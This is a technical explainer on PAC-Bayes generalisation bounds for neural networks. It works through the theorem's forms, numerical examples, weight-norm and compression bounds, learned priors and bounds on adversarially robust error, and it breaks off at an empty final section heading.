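# PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds for neural networks: why they are loose and how they compare with measured robustness

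## What does a PAC-Bayes bound say, and what is it compared with?

PAC-Bayes bounds are a family of theorems in statistical learning theory that give an upper limit on a classifier's error on new data. The limit can be computed from the training data alone. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", because the limit holds with high probability, not with certainty. "Bayes" refers to two probability distributions in the theorem, a "prior" and a "posterior", though neither has to express anyone's beliefs. David McAllester proved early versions in the late 1990s. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gave the first limits below 100% for neural networks with many more weights than training examples. According to *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026), the strongest computable guarantees for deep networks have mostly come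 from PAC-Bayes and compression arguments. How loose these bounds are therefore largely determines how much theory can currently guarantee about a trained network.

### Training error, test error and the gap

An image classifier assigns each image to a class. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it makes few mistakes on a fixed set of labelled images. Its training error is the share of those images that it misclassifies, and its test error is the share of new images from the same source that it misclassifies. Researchers can't measure the error over every image the source might produce, so they estimate it on a held-out test set. With 10,000 test images, the estimate is good. Dziugaite and Roy found that a statistical upper limit on their networks' test error was only half a percentage point above the measured value.

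The generalisation gap is the error on new data minus the training error. One network, trained to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, misclassified 0.1% of its training images and 1.8% of the test images, a gap of 1.7 percentage points. A network of the same design, trained on randomly assigned labels, had a training error of 0.7% and a test error of 50.8%. A low training error therefore does not by itself guarantee a low test error, and a useful limit on test error must also depend on some quantity that differs between these two networks.

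The crudest bound uses the number of networks that training could have picked from. If there are M of them and n training examples, then with probability at least 1−δ no network's error on new data exceeds its training error by more than √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)). *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) considers a small network with about a million weights, each either +1 or −1, and 10,000 training images. M is then 2 to the power of about a million, and the formula gives a limit of roughly 590% on that excess. A PAC-Bayes bound replaces ln M with a term that depends on how far training departed from a starting guess.

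### Prior, posterior and stochastic network

That starting guess is the prior, a probability distribution over weights chosen without the data used in the bound. The posterior is a second distribution over weights, chosen after training. Both are often Gaussian, with the prior centred on the random initial weights and the posterior centred near the trained weights. A stochastic network classifies each image using a new set of weights drawn from the posterior. Its error is the average error of networks drawn this way.

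The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. It is the average, over weights drawn from the posterior, of the natural logarithm of posterior density divided by prior density, and its unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits). It is zero when the two distributions are identical. If both are Gaussians with the same spread σ in every direction and their centres are a distance d apart, the divergence is d²/(2σ²), so 5,000 nats corresponds to a displacement of 100σ. A larger σ gives a smaller divergence for the same displacement, but noisier weights usually also make more mistakes on the training set.

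Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this approach to a restaurant where guests pay on the way out for the dishes they took. Older bounds, which depend on the richness of the whole class of networks, are like a restaurant that charges everyone the full price at the door. However, PAC-Bayes bounds concern an average over a distribution of networks, and as Bernstein (2023) points out in *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons*, they leave open how well any individual network generalises.

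### The theorem in two forms

The better-known form, which goes back to McAllester, adds a square root to the training error:

error on new data ≤ training error + √[ (KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ]

Both errors are averages over the posterior. KL is the divergence of the posterior from the prior, n is the number of training examples used to evaluate the bound, and δ is the probability of failure we accept. McAllester's constants were somewhat larger. The term 2√n comes from Maurer's *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2004), whose proof holds for n ≥ 8.

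The tighter form, due to John Langford and Matthias Seeger, uses a KL divergence between two error rates instead of two distributions over weights. For an observed rate q and a true rate p, this binary divergence is

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p))

and the theorem is

kl(training error ‖ error on new data) ≤ (KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

To get a limit from the inequality, one holds the training error fixed and searches numerically for the largest error on new data that satisfies it. This is called inverting the binary divergence. *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) derives the square-root form using Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p−q)², which replaces the binary divergence with a quadratic that can be solved by hand. This makes the limit much looser when errors are small, and networks are trained to have small errors. With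 no training errors and a fixed divergence between posterior and prior, the inverted limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the square-root limit shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

Each term in the bound can be traced to a step in its short proof. If a network is fixed before the data are seen, its training error will probably be close to its true error. Maurer proved that the average of exp(n·kl) over all possible training sets is at most 2√n, where kl is the binary divergence between the two errors. The same limit holds when we also average over networks drawn from the prior, because the prior does not depend on the training set. By Markov's inequality, the prior average on the actual training set is therefore at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof then passes from prior to posterior. The posterior average of any quantity is at most the KL divergence between posterior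 and prior plus the logarithm of the prior average of the quantity's exponential. This inequality is not probabilistic, so it holds for every posterior at once. The proof applies it to n·kl and divides by n. Because the binary divergence is convex, the kl between the average errors is at most the average kl, which gives the bound.

The probability 1−δ refers to the draw of the training set. With δ = 0.05, the inequality holds for every posterior simultaneously on at least 95% of such draws. The 95% is not a share of images or of the networks in the posterior. Because the inequality covers every posterior, a researcher can choose the posterior after looking at the data, and can even choose it to make the bound small. The guarantee no longer holds if new images come from a different source, or if somebody tries several priors and reports the best result as if it were the only one. Dziugaite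 and Roy chose the spread of their prior after seeing the data, and accounted for this by dividing δ among the candidate values. They set aside a further 0.01 for the error in estimating the stochastic network's training error from random draws of its weights, so their bounds hold with probability 0.965.

### A worked example

Take n = 60,000 training images, δ = 0.05, a divergence of 5,000 nats and a training error of 2%. The logarithm ln(2√n/δ) is 9.19. In the square-root form, 5,009.19 divided by 120,000 is 0.0417, whose root is 0.204, and the limit on the error is 22.4%. In the inverted form the right-hand side is 5,009.19 divided by 60,000, or 0.0835. The largest error on new data compatible with that is 13.4%. The same divergence gives quite different results at other training errors:

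| Training error | Square-root form | Inverted form |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.4% | 8.0% |
| 2% | 22.4% | 13.4% |
| 40% | 60.4% | 60.3% |

Inversion more than halves the limit when the network makes no training errors, and gains almost nothing at 40%.

A divergence of 5,000 nats is realistic. Dziugaite and Roy obtained 5,144 nats and a limit of 16.1% for one digit classifier, while the stochastic network misclassified 3.4% of test images. Nearly all of the excess in the example comes from the divergence. Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the square-root limit by about 0.02 percentage points, but reducing that limit to 3% would require a divergence below 3 nats. With the inverted form, a divergence of about 107 nats would be enough.

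As the divergence grows, the bound eventually becomes uninformative. A limit of 100% or more is vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 100%. With no training errors, the square-root form reaches 100% when the divergence is close to 2n, here 119,991 nats. The inverted form always stays below 100%, but it can still be too weak to be useful. At the same divergence it gives 86.5%, only slightly below the 90% error rate of guessing at random among ten equally common digits.

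A vacuous bound is a defect only when the network generalises. Dziugaite and Roy found a divergence of 201,131 nats and a square-root term of 135% for the network trained on random labels. That network had learned nothing that carried over to new images, so any valid bound had to be high. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports classical PAC-Bayes bounds for two networks that do generalise. The bound is 153.4% for a small convolutional network with a test error of 1.00%, and 287.7% for a wider one with a test error of 1.02%.

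### Perturbed inputs

Everything so far concerns unaltered images. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to cause a mistake. For example, a person still sees a cat in the altered photograph, but the network labels it a dog. The limit ε is the maximum size of the change. With ε = 8/255, each colour value in the photograph, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8.

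Robust error is the share of new inputs for which some perturbation within the limit causes a misclassification. A cat photograph that the network labels correctly still counts as an error if any permitted change makes the network label it "dog". *Ignition Phase* (2025) defines robust error formally in the usual way, as the average over new inputs of the largest loss within distance ε of each input. The unchanged image is also within the limit, so robust error is never below test error.

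Adversarial training is the standard countermeasure. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes it as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the perturbation that most raises the current network's loss, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. In practice, the network trains on the cat photograph with the most misleading alteration the search has found, still labelled "cat". The paper's best network for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks tried. That was a notable result in 2017, but the measured robust error was still 54%.

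The robust generalisation gap is the difference between error on new data and error on training data when both are under attack. If a network withstands the attack on 90 of 100 training photographs but on only 50 of 100 new ones, the gap is 40 points. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) computes the gap this way, using a named attack on both sets of data. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that robust training error can be low while robust test error stays high. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), the gap widened during training, as robust training error kept falling after robust test error had begun to rise. The effect was stronger for larger ε.

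The PAC-Bayes theorem applies to robust error with little change, because it requires only a loss between 0 and 1 for each network and example. The loss can be set to 1 if some permitted perturbation causes a misclassification, and 0 otherwise. Both forms of the bound then limit the robust error of the stochastic network. The training term is difficult to compute because it requires the worst perturbation of every training image, which an attack may fail to find. Using the training error under a particular attack gives a valid bound on the error on new examples under that same attack, but not on robust error.

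### Three comparisons

When researchers call a bound loose, they may be comparing it with any of three things, and the size of the gap depends on which one.

The simplest comparison is between the bound and the test error. If the stochastic network in the worked example misclassifies 2.5% of test images, the square-root limit of 22.4% is about nine times the test error. The bound covers only the stochastic network, not the ordinary trained one. In the digit experiment above, the stochastic network had a test error of 3.4% and the ordinary network 1.8%, so comparing the bound with the ordinary network's error makes it look looser than it is.

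We can also subtract the training error from both sides and compare a bound on the gap with the measured gap. In the example, the bound on the gap is 20.4 points and the measured gap is 0.5, so the same theorem applied to the same network now looks about forty times too high. Both ratios are correct, but a bound on the gap can be below 100 points and still be useless if the training error is high. For example, a robust training error of 50% and a gap of at most 55 points only limit the robust error to 105%.

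Comparing a bound on robust error with the error measured under an attack needs the most care. An attack can miss harmful perturbations that exist, so the measured error can underestimate robust error on the test images used but cannot overestimate it. Sampling error aside, robust error lies between the measurement and the bound, and a weak attack may account for part of the gap. The bound's training term also adds to the gap, because in many bounds it counts more than outright mistakes. *S2O* (2026), for instance, uses a margin loss that counts every training image whose margin (the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class) is no larger than a chosen threshold. A perturbed photograph that the network labels correctly, but only narrowly, can therefore raise the bound without adding to the measured error. A weak attack cannot explain any part of a bound above 100%,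 since robust error cannot exceed that, and some bounds computed from the norms of a network's weights exceed one million percent.

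## Why are bounds computed from weight norms so large?

A weight-norm bound applies to one fixed network and depends mainly on the norms of its weight matrices. Anyone with the trained weights and the margins on the training set can compute it quickly, without optimising a posterior or running noisy copies of the network. Several later papers build on the version in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017). Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro wanted to explain why networks with far more weights than training examples generalise at all, which bounds based on the number of parameters can't do. Theorists already knew that generalisation in linear classifiers depends on the norm of the weights and the margin rather than the number of weights.

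The weight-norm bound of Neyshabur and colleagues follows from the PAC-Bayes theorem. It replaces the quantities in that theorem with worst-case formulas, whereas Dziugaite and Roy evaluated them numerically. Each replacement is valid but raises the bound, and most of the increases multiply.

The derivation assumes a network with d layers, each with at most h units, and ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. Each input vector has norm at most B. The weight matrix in layer i has spectral norm sᵢ and Frobenius norm Fᵢ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ratio Fᵢ²/sᵢ² ranges from 1, when the matrix responds to only one direction, to h, when it stretches all h directions equally.

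### Noise on the weights

The proof adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight. The posterior is therefore a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, and the prior is a Gaussian with the same σ centred at zero. The KL divergence between them is the sum of all squared weights divided by 2σ². The weights are fixed, so only a larger σ can reduce the divergence, and the rest of the proof derives the largest σ for which the argument holds.

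Centring the prior at zero loosens the bound, because the divergence then depends on the full length of the weight vector and not on how far training moved it. Dziugaite and Roy avoided this by centring their prior on the random initial weights. Other weight-norm bounds allow a similar correction because they contain "reference matrices" that are fixed in advance. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) compares these matrices to the prior in a PAC-Bayes bound and notes that traditional bounds typically improve when the initial weights serve as the reference.

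Using the same noise scale σ for every weight also makes the bound larger. A trained network usually tolerates large changes to some weights but not to others. A shared σ must be small enough for the most sensitive weights, and because the divergence grows as 1/σ², this increases the contribution of all the other weights too.

### How far noise can move the output

The central step is a weight-perturbation lemma. Let uᵢ be the spectral norm of the noise in layer i, and suppose uᵢ is at most sᵢ/d in every layer. Then for every input of length up to B, the vector of output scores moves by at most

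e · B · (Π sᵢ) · (Σ uᵢ/sᵢ)

where e is about 2.718, Π multiplies over the layers and Σ adds over them.

The proof goes through the network one layer at a time. If noise in the earlier layers has moved the signal some distance, the next layer multiplies that distance by at most the sum of its own spectral norm and its noise's spectral norm. This sum is at most (1 + 1/d) times the layer's own spectral norm. The layer's noise also adds a displacement of at most the noise's spectral norm times the length of the incoming signal. That length is at most B times the product of the earlier layers' spectral norms. ReLU can't increase a distance. Over d layers, the factors of (1 + 1/d) multiply to at most e.

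This reasoning is correct, but it assumes that each layer's output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Consider a layer with 1,000 units, a spectral norm of 2 and a squared Frobenius norm of 400. Noise in the previous layer pushes the signal in a random direction, and this matrix multiplies the length of a random vector by about √(400/1,000), or 0.63, whereas the lemma uses 2. Ledent and colleagues make the same point about the signal itself, noting that the product of spectral norms usually greatly overestimates the activation lengths measured in a trained network.

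The lemma also holds for every vector of length up to B. Most such vectors look like static rather than the images in the data, but the proof requires the noise to be harmless on them too.

### Choosing the noise so that the margin survives

Applying the lemma requires a bound on the spectral norm of a matrix of Gaussian noise. Neyshabur and colleagues use a tail inequality from random-matrix theory, which shows that the norm is at most σ√(2h ln(4dh)) in all d layers at once with probability at least one half. This is how the width h enters the bound. The spectral norm of a large square Gaussian matrix is close to 2σ√h, so the √h reflects the norm's actual size, while the logarithm comes from the inequality. With three layers of 1,000 units, the inequality gives 4.3σ√h, about twice the typical value.

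The proof then requires every output score to move by less than a quarter of the margin γ. Putting the random-matrix limit into the lemma and solving for σ gives

σ = γ / (42 · d · B · β^(d−1) · √(h ln(4dh)))

where β is the geometric mean of the spectral norms. Using one β for all layers loses nothing. In a ReLU network one can double the weights of one layer and halve those of another without changing any output, so the proof may assume that all the spectral norms are equal.

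Because β depends on the training data, the prior cannot use it directly. The proof instead divides δ among a grid of candidate values for β, as Dziugaite and Roy did for the spread of their prior. For three layers and 60,000 examples, the grid has about 19 values, which adds only about 3 nats. Rounding β to a grid value changes σ by a further factor of at most e, which is already included in the 42.

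### The return to a fixed network

With this σ, the divergence is at most

KL ≤ (42²/2) · B² d² h ln(4dh) · (Π sᵢ²) · (Σ Fᵢ²/sᵢ²) / γ²

up to the rounding of β. To get from the noisy networks to the fixed one, the proof discards every draw of the noise that moves some score by γ/4 or more on some input. At least half of the probability remains. Under the remaining draws, the margin between any two classes shifts by less than γ/2. If the fixed network misclassifies an image, every remaining noisy network has a margin below γ/2 on it. Likewise, if a noisy network has a margin of at most γ/2 on a training image, the fixed network has a margin below γ there. The result is

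error on new data ≤ margin training error + 4√[ (KL + ln(6n/δ)) / (n−1) ]

where the margin training error is the share of training images on which the fixed network's margin is at most γ.

Making the guarantee apply to a single network loosens the bound. The margin training error also counts correct predictions with margins too small to meet the threshold γ. A smaller γ lowers this error, but the divergence then grows as 1/γ². Discarding some of the random draws can raise the divergence to 2(KL + 1), and the proof starts from an early form of the theorem with larger constants. As a result, for the same large divergence, the square-root term is about 5.7 times the one in the McAllester form given earlier.

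Substituting the divergence and hiding constant factors in O(·) gives the bound in its usual form:

error on new data ≤ margin training error + O( √[ (B² d² h ln(dh) · (Π sᵢ²) · (Σ Fᵢ²/sᵢ²) + ln(dn/δ)) / (γ² n) ] )

*PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) proves that the same formula bounds robust error if B + ε replaces B and the training margins are measured under the worst perturbation.

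### A three-layer example

A network might have d = 3 and h = 1,000, with every spectral norm equal to 2 and every ratio Fᵢ²/sᵢ² equal to 100. If B = 10, γ = 1 and n = 60,000, the quantity under the root is about 2.3 million. The main term is therefore about 1,500, and any value above 1 makes the bound vacuous.

| Factor | Value under the root | Effect on the main term |
|---|---|---|
| Width, h | 1,000 | × 31.6 |
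| Sum of Fᵢ²/sᵢ² | 300 | × 17.3 |
| Squared input length, B² | 100 | × 10 |
| Product of sᵢ² | 64 | × 8 |
| Squared depth, d² | 9 | × 3 |
| ln(dh) | 8.0 | × 2.8 |
| Training examples, 1/n | 1/60,000 | ÷ 245 |

Width contributes the most, a factor of almost 90 if we include its logarithm. More data would help only slowly, since bringing the main term down to 1 would take about 138 billion training examples.

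The product of spectral norms is small here only because the network is shallow. Each further layer with a spectral norm of 2 doubles the main term, even before counting the depth factor and the longer sum. In a ten-layer network of this kind, the product alone would contribute a factor of 1,024. Scaling the weights down does not tighten the bound, because the bound depends on the ratio of the product to the margin. Halving every weight in the three-layer network divides the product by eight, but it also divides every output score, and therefore every margin, by eight.

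The example so far ignores constants. With the constants from the proof, σ is about two millionths, while a typical weight in a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix of this kind is about 0.02. Noise ten thousand times smaller than the weights is a very cautious choice. The divergence is then 1.4 × 10¹⁴ nats and the square-root term is about 195,000. By comparison, Dziugaite and Roy's divergence for a digit classifier is 5,144 nats. Neyshabur and colleagues describe Dziugaite and Roy's numerically computed bounds as much tighter than their own.

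In this example, the weight-norm bound is larger than the classical bound based on the VC dimension, which measures how many different labellings a class of networks can produce and grows with the number of parameters. Without constants and logarithms, the main term of the VC bound is √(d²h²/n), or about 12, while that of the weight-norm bound is about 540. Neyshabur and colleagues found that in the most favourable case, where B² · (Π sᵢ²)/γ² is close to 1, their bound is the smaller one only if the ratio Fᵢ/sᵢ is well below √(h/d). The example comes reasonably close to meeting the condition on the ratio, which is 10 while √(h/d) is 18, but B² · (Π sᵢ²)/γ² is 6,400.

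*Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) derives a similar bound by a different route, with the same product of spectral norms and the same weakness. Its improved form replaces √h · Fᵢ with the sum of the lengths of the individual units' weight vectors. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that this form is never worse than their own bound. But the sum equals √h · Fᵢ when all units in a layer have weight vectors of the same length, so the width factor remains in that case.

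### What recent bounds improve

In *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, Yi, Jin and colleagues (January 2026) address two of these losses, the shared noise scale and the random-matrix inequality. Their posterior can have different amounts of noise in different directions. A "sensitivity matrix" A describes which directions matter. A must be large enough that the length of A times the noise vector is always at least the change in the network's output. Given A, they minimise an upper bound on the KL divergence over all noise covariances. The solution has a closed form, with less noise where A is large. Because the argument uses the length of a vector instead of the spectral norm of a random matrix, the factor ln(dh) disappears.

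How much this helps depends on the structure of A. For fully connected networks, only the factor h ln(dh) in the formula changes, and the example shows the effect. All values in the table omit constants, and the last row assumes K = 10 classes.

| Bound | Width-related factor | Main term in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues | h ln(dh) | about 1,500 |
| Yi and colleagues, diagonal A | h² | about 17,000 |
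| Yi and colleagues, low-rank A | K | about 54 |

The diagonal version is always valid, but for wide networks it is looser than the 2017 bound. The low-rank version is a large improvement. It relies on the observation that a network with K output scores can respond to small changes in a layer's weights along at most K directions. It should be used with care because its proof approximates the change in the output to first order and drops the remainder. The proof also uses one set of K directions per layer, although these directions generally differ between inputs and the noise has to be harmless on all inputs at once. Yi and colleagues state that the bound remains valid only in its diagonal form if the architecture does not enforce the assumed structure. The figure of 54 is therefore better read as a target for an ordinary fully connected network than as a guaranteed bound.

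The framework fits convolutional networks better. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of the image, so its full weight matrix contains many copies of a few numbers. The new bounds count each filter once, which can make the norm-dependent part up to h times smaller, according to Yi and colleagues. The proof for one type of convolution works in the frequency domain and treats ReLU as if it acted separately on each frequency, which is only approximately true. The proof for another type avoids the first-order approximation but relies on a limit for very large matrices.

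All of these bounds still multiply norms across the layers, using spectral norms for fully connected networks and filter norms for convolutional ones. The paper reports no experiments and does not compute any of its bounds for a trained network, so the improvement has so far been shown only in the formulas. A follow-up, *Topology-Aware PAC-Bayesian Generalization Analysis for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), designs sensitivity matrices in the same way for graph neural networks.

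Other researchers have worked on the product of spectral norms itself, using covering numbers (counts of how many networks suffice to approximate all the others) instead of PAC-Bayes. Ledent and colleagues build on the observation that trained weight matrices are often close to low rank, meaning that a few directions account for most of what they do. Their bound has an adjustable index p for each layer, which can be chosen after training. Lowering p reduces the power to which the product enters, and at p = 0 the product disappears, leaving roughly a count of the free parameters in low-rank matrices. If each matrix in the example had a rank of exactly 100, the main term would be about 5.5 without constants and logarithms. That is far below 1,500 but still vacuous, and the reduction comes from removing most of the bound's dependence on weight norms. Another version replaces part of the product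 with the measured lengths of the activations.

*Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) extends this approach to Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Earlier Transformer bounds contain a factor that can grow as C^L, where L is the number of layers and C depends on the spectral norms. The new bounds reduce the exponent when the weight matrices are close to low rank. On a family of small BERT language models, estimates of the leading factor grew more slowly with depth and width than those for an earlier bound. The comparison covers only growth rates, so the new bounds could still be vacuous.

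### Has any weight-norm bound come out non-vacuous?

For networks that people would actually use, these bounds are mostly too large to be informative. Ledent and colleagues describe the traditional bounds as "largely vacuous by large margins". Xiao and colleagues compute values above a billion for image classifiers, and say that making such bounds small in practice is an open problem, with or without an adversary.

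Bounds based on the path norm have fared little better. The path norm combines the products of the weights along every route from an input to an output, so it doesn't multiply one worst case per layer. Dziugaite and Roy tracked such a bound during training. It was already vacuous at the usual random initialisation, so they started from much smaller weights, but it still became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data. A very strong penalty on the path norm kept the bound below 100%, but only at the level of guessing between two classes. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) tested bounds of this type on ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers, trained on about 1.27 million ImageNet photographs. Sparse versions of one ResNet had much smaller path norms and still performed well. It remained open whether some way of training could produce both a good network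 and an informative bound.

The most encouraging result comes from *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks* (Galanti, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which describes its bound values as "almost non-vacuous" on several simple classification tasks. The bound uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of networks can fit random labels, rather than PAC-Bayes. Like the convolutional bounds of Yi and colleagues, it uses the norms of the filters instead of those of the full weight matrices. A layer that applies its filter at 100 positions has a full matrix whose Frobenius norm is ten times that of the filter, and older bounds multiply this factor over all the layers, so the difference is large in deep networks.

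Galanti and colleagues also trained their networks to keep the weights small, using weight decay, weight normalisation and a squared-error loss. The more common cross-entropy loss keeps increasing the weights after a network has fitted its training data, and they suggest that this explains some of the poor results others had reported for weight-norm bounds. If they are right, part of the looseness comes from the training method and not from the mathematics. The evidence is limited to easy tasks, though, and even there the bounds' values were only "almost" informative.

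## How close to the test error can a PAC-Bayes bound be brought?

Dziugaite and Roy searched numerically for the posterior that minimises the bound, instead of relying on worst-case formulas. John Langford and Rich Caruana had tried something similar in 2001 on networks with two hidden units, changing one weight at a time to see how much noise it tolerated. In a network with hundreds of thousands of weights, changing one often has no visible effect, so this method can't show how much noise all the weights tolerate together.

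### Optimising the posterior

Dziugaite and Roy started from an ordinary trained network and placed a Gaussian posterior around its weights, with a separate spread for each weight. They then adjusted the centres and spreads to minimise the training loss of the noisy network plus the square-root term of the bound, which left the most noise on the weights that affect the training loss least.

The share of misclassified images changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so during the search they used the logistic loss, which is smooth and never below that share. At each of 200,000 steps, they estimated the gradient from one draw of the noisy weights. Afterwards they counted actual mistakes over 150,000 draws and computed the bound from the inverted form. A poor search makes the bound higher but doesn't invalidate it.

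The experiments used 55,000 training images from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, with the digits 0–4 as one class and 5–9 as the other. All the networks were fully connected.

| Hidden layers | Weights | KL divergence (nats) | Test error, ordinary network | Test error, stochastic network | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 5,144 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 5,977 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 17.9% |
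| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 5,791 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 17.0% |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 6,534 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 18.6% |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 20.1% |

The bounds are roughly five to six times the stochastic networks' test error, but they were still a large advance. The best available estimates of the VC dimension for these networks ranged from 26 million to 187 million, at least 470 times the number of training images, and a VC bound becomes vacuous at a much smaller ratio. The search also moved the centre of the posterior, but the original trained weights stayed closer to that centre than a typical random draw from the posterior. This fits the hypothesis behind the method, that ordinary training finds networks surrounded by a large region of other networks that are nearly as good.

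The run on random labels shows that the search can stop far from the best posterior. The stochastic network's training error rose only to 11.2%, and the bound stayed vacuous. A posterior equal to the prior would have had a divergence of zero, a training error near 50% and a bound only one or two percentage points above that error. The search may also have missed better posteriors for the true labels, in which case the bounds in the table are higher than they need to be.

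### Priors learned from part of the data

Even with a perfect search, the bound includes a penalty for the distance between the random initial weights and the trained ones. A learned prior avoids most of this penalty. One trains a network on part of the data, centres the prior on the result, and evaluates the bound on the remaining examples. The theorem still holds because the prior has to be independent only of the examples used in the bound. Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor used this idea in 2006, before deep networks were common, and Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues returned to it in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2021).

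The earlier worked example had 60,000 images, a training error of 2% and a divergence of 5,000 nats, and its inverted limit was 13.4%. If half of the images are used to learn the prior and the divergence falls to 5 nats, the limit drops to about 2.5%, even though only 30,000 images remain for computing the bound.

Real networks show gains of this size. According to the comparison in *Escaping Parameter Space*, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reached a bound of about 2.3% on the ten-digit MNIST task for a stochastic network with a test error of about 1.4%. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) used the same training method with a convolutional network and learned the prior from 20% of the training images. The divergence was 4.7 nats, the bound 2.3% and the test error 0.8%. For CIFAR-10, the paper used a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers, and learned the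 prior from 60% or 70% of the images. The divergence was 1.6 nats, and the bound was 14.0% for a stochastic network with a test error of 11.3%.

The divergence is so small that the posterior has hardly moved from the prior. The logarithmic term in the theorem is about 10 at the 99% confidence that Bazinet and colleagues used, so it adds more to the bound than the divergence does. The network did almost all of its learning before the bound was applied, and the rest of the data served mainly to check the result. For this reason, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, left learned priors out of their experiments. They argue that on CIFAR-10 the method amounts to splitting the data into training and test sets, with the PAC-Bayes machinery added on top.

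### Compressing the network

The divergence can also be small if the network has a short description. Suppose that, before seeing the data, one fixes a code that turns networks into strings of bits, and a prior that gives a network with an l-bit description a probability of about 2 to the power −l. The posterior can then put all its weight on a single network, so the bound covers that fixed network without any need for noise. The divergence from the prior is about 0.69 nats per bit of the description, plus a small term for encoding the description's length.

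Storing the smallest single-layer network in the table above at 32 bits per weight takes 15 million bits. With 60,000 training images, a description of that length would make the square-root term about 930%. A divergence of 5,000 nats corresponds to a description of only about 7,200 bits, so the network would have to be compressed by a factor of about 2,000.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues obtained an error bound of about 46% in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2019) for a compressed LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with a test error of about 1% on MNIST. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues lowered this bound to 11.6% in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022). They restricted the weights to a low-dimensional subspace, so that a few coordinates specify the whole network, and rounded those coordinates to a small set of values.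 Their bounds were much weaker on harder tasks, at about 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 94.6% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. All these figures come from the comparison in *Escaping Parameter Space*.

In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues extended compression bounds to language models with SubLoRA, which keeps the random initial weights fixed and trains only a small, compressible addition to them. The guarantee covers the compressed model, which can be noticeably worse than one trained without this restriction.

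Compression can also be combined with pretraining, which raises the same question as learned priors. Bazinet and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on half of their CIFAR-10 training data and used SubLoRA to train on the rest. The best bound, 20.2%, came from an update of only about 30 bytes. They report that the network improved only marginally, if at all, after pretraining, so the best bound was obtained by learning almost nothing from the remaining data.

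### Tighter inequalities

Other gains come from the mathematics alone. Write B for the right-hand side of the Langford–Seeger theorem, (KL + ln(2√n/δ))/n. García-Pérez and colleagues prove that

error on new data ≤ training error + B + √(2 · training error · B)

In the worked example this gives 16.1%, compared with 22.4% for the square-root form and 13.4% for numerical inversion. A closed formula of this kind cannot give a tighter bound than inversion, because it relaxes the same inequality.

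The inverted bound is most useful in the search for a posterior. An optimiser that minimises a looser formula trades training error against divergence at the wrong rate, so it ends at a posterior that is not the best one for the inverted bound. García-Pérez and colleagues therefore also derive the gradient of the inverted bound, so that an optimiser can minimise it directly.

For fully connected networks on ten-digit MNIST, with priors chosen without using any data, the bound on the error was 42.5% after training with an older formula and 33.5% with the new one. Tuning the weight on the divergence term during training brought the bound to 31.5% for all three training objectives. The older formula, when well tuned, therefore does as well as the new one on this task.

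Optimising for the guarantee also made the network less accurate. The stochastic network with the 33.5% limit misclassified 16.3% of the test images, far more than an ordinary digit classifier does. The bound grows with divergence from the prior, so minimising the bound kept the network near the prior, where it made more mistakes.

The effect was stronger on CIFAR-10. The best bound was 73.8%, for a four-layer convolutional network with fewer than 10,000 weights. For larger models, the optimiser moved the posterior back to the prior, where the divergence is zero and the network's predictions are no better than chance. García-Pérez and colleagues describe their CIFAR-10 bounds as the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks, but the compression bound of 58.2% is lower and three years older.

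### Where the remaining excess comes from

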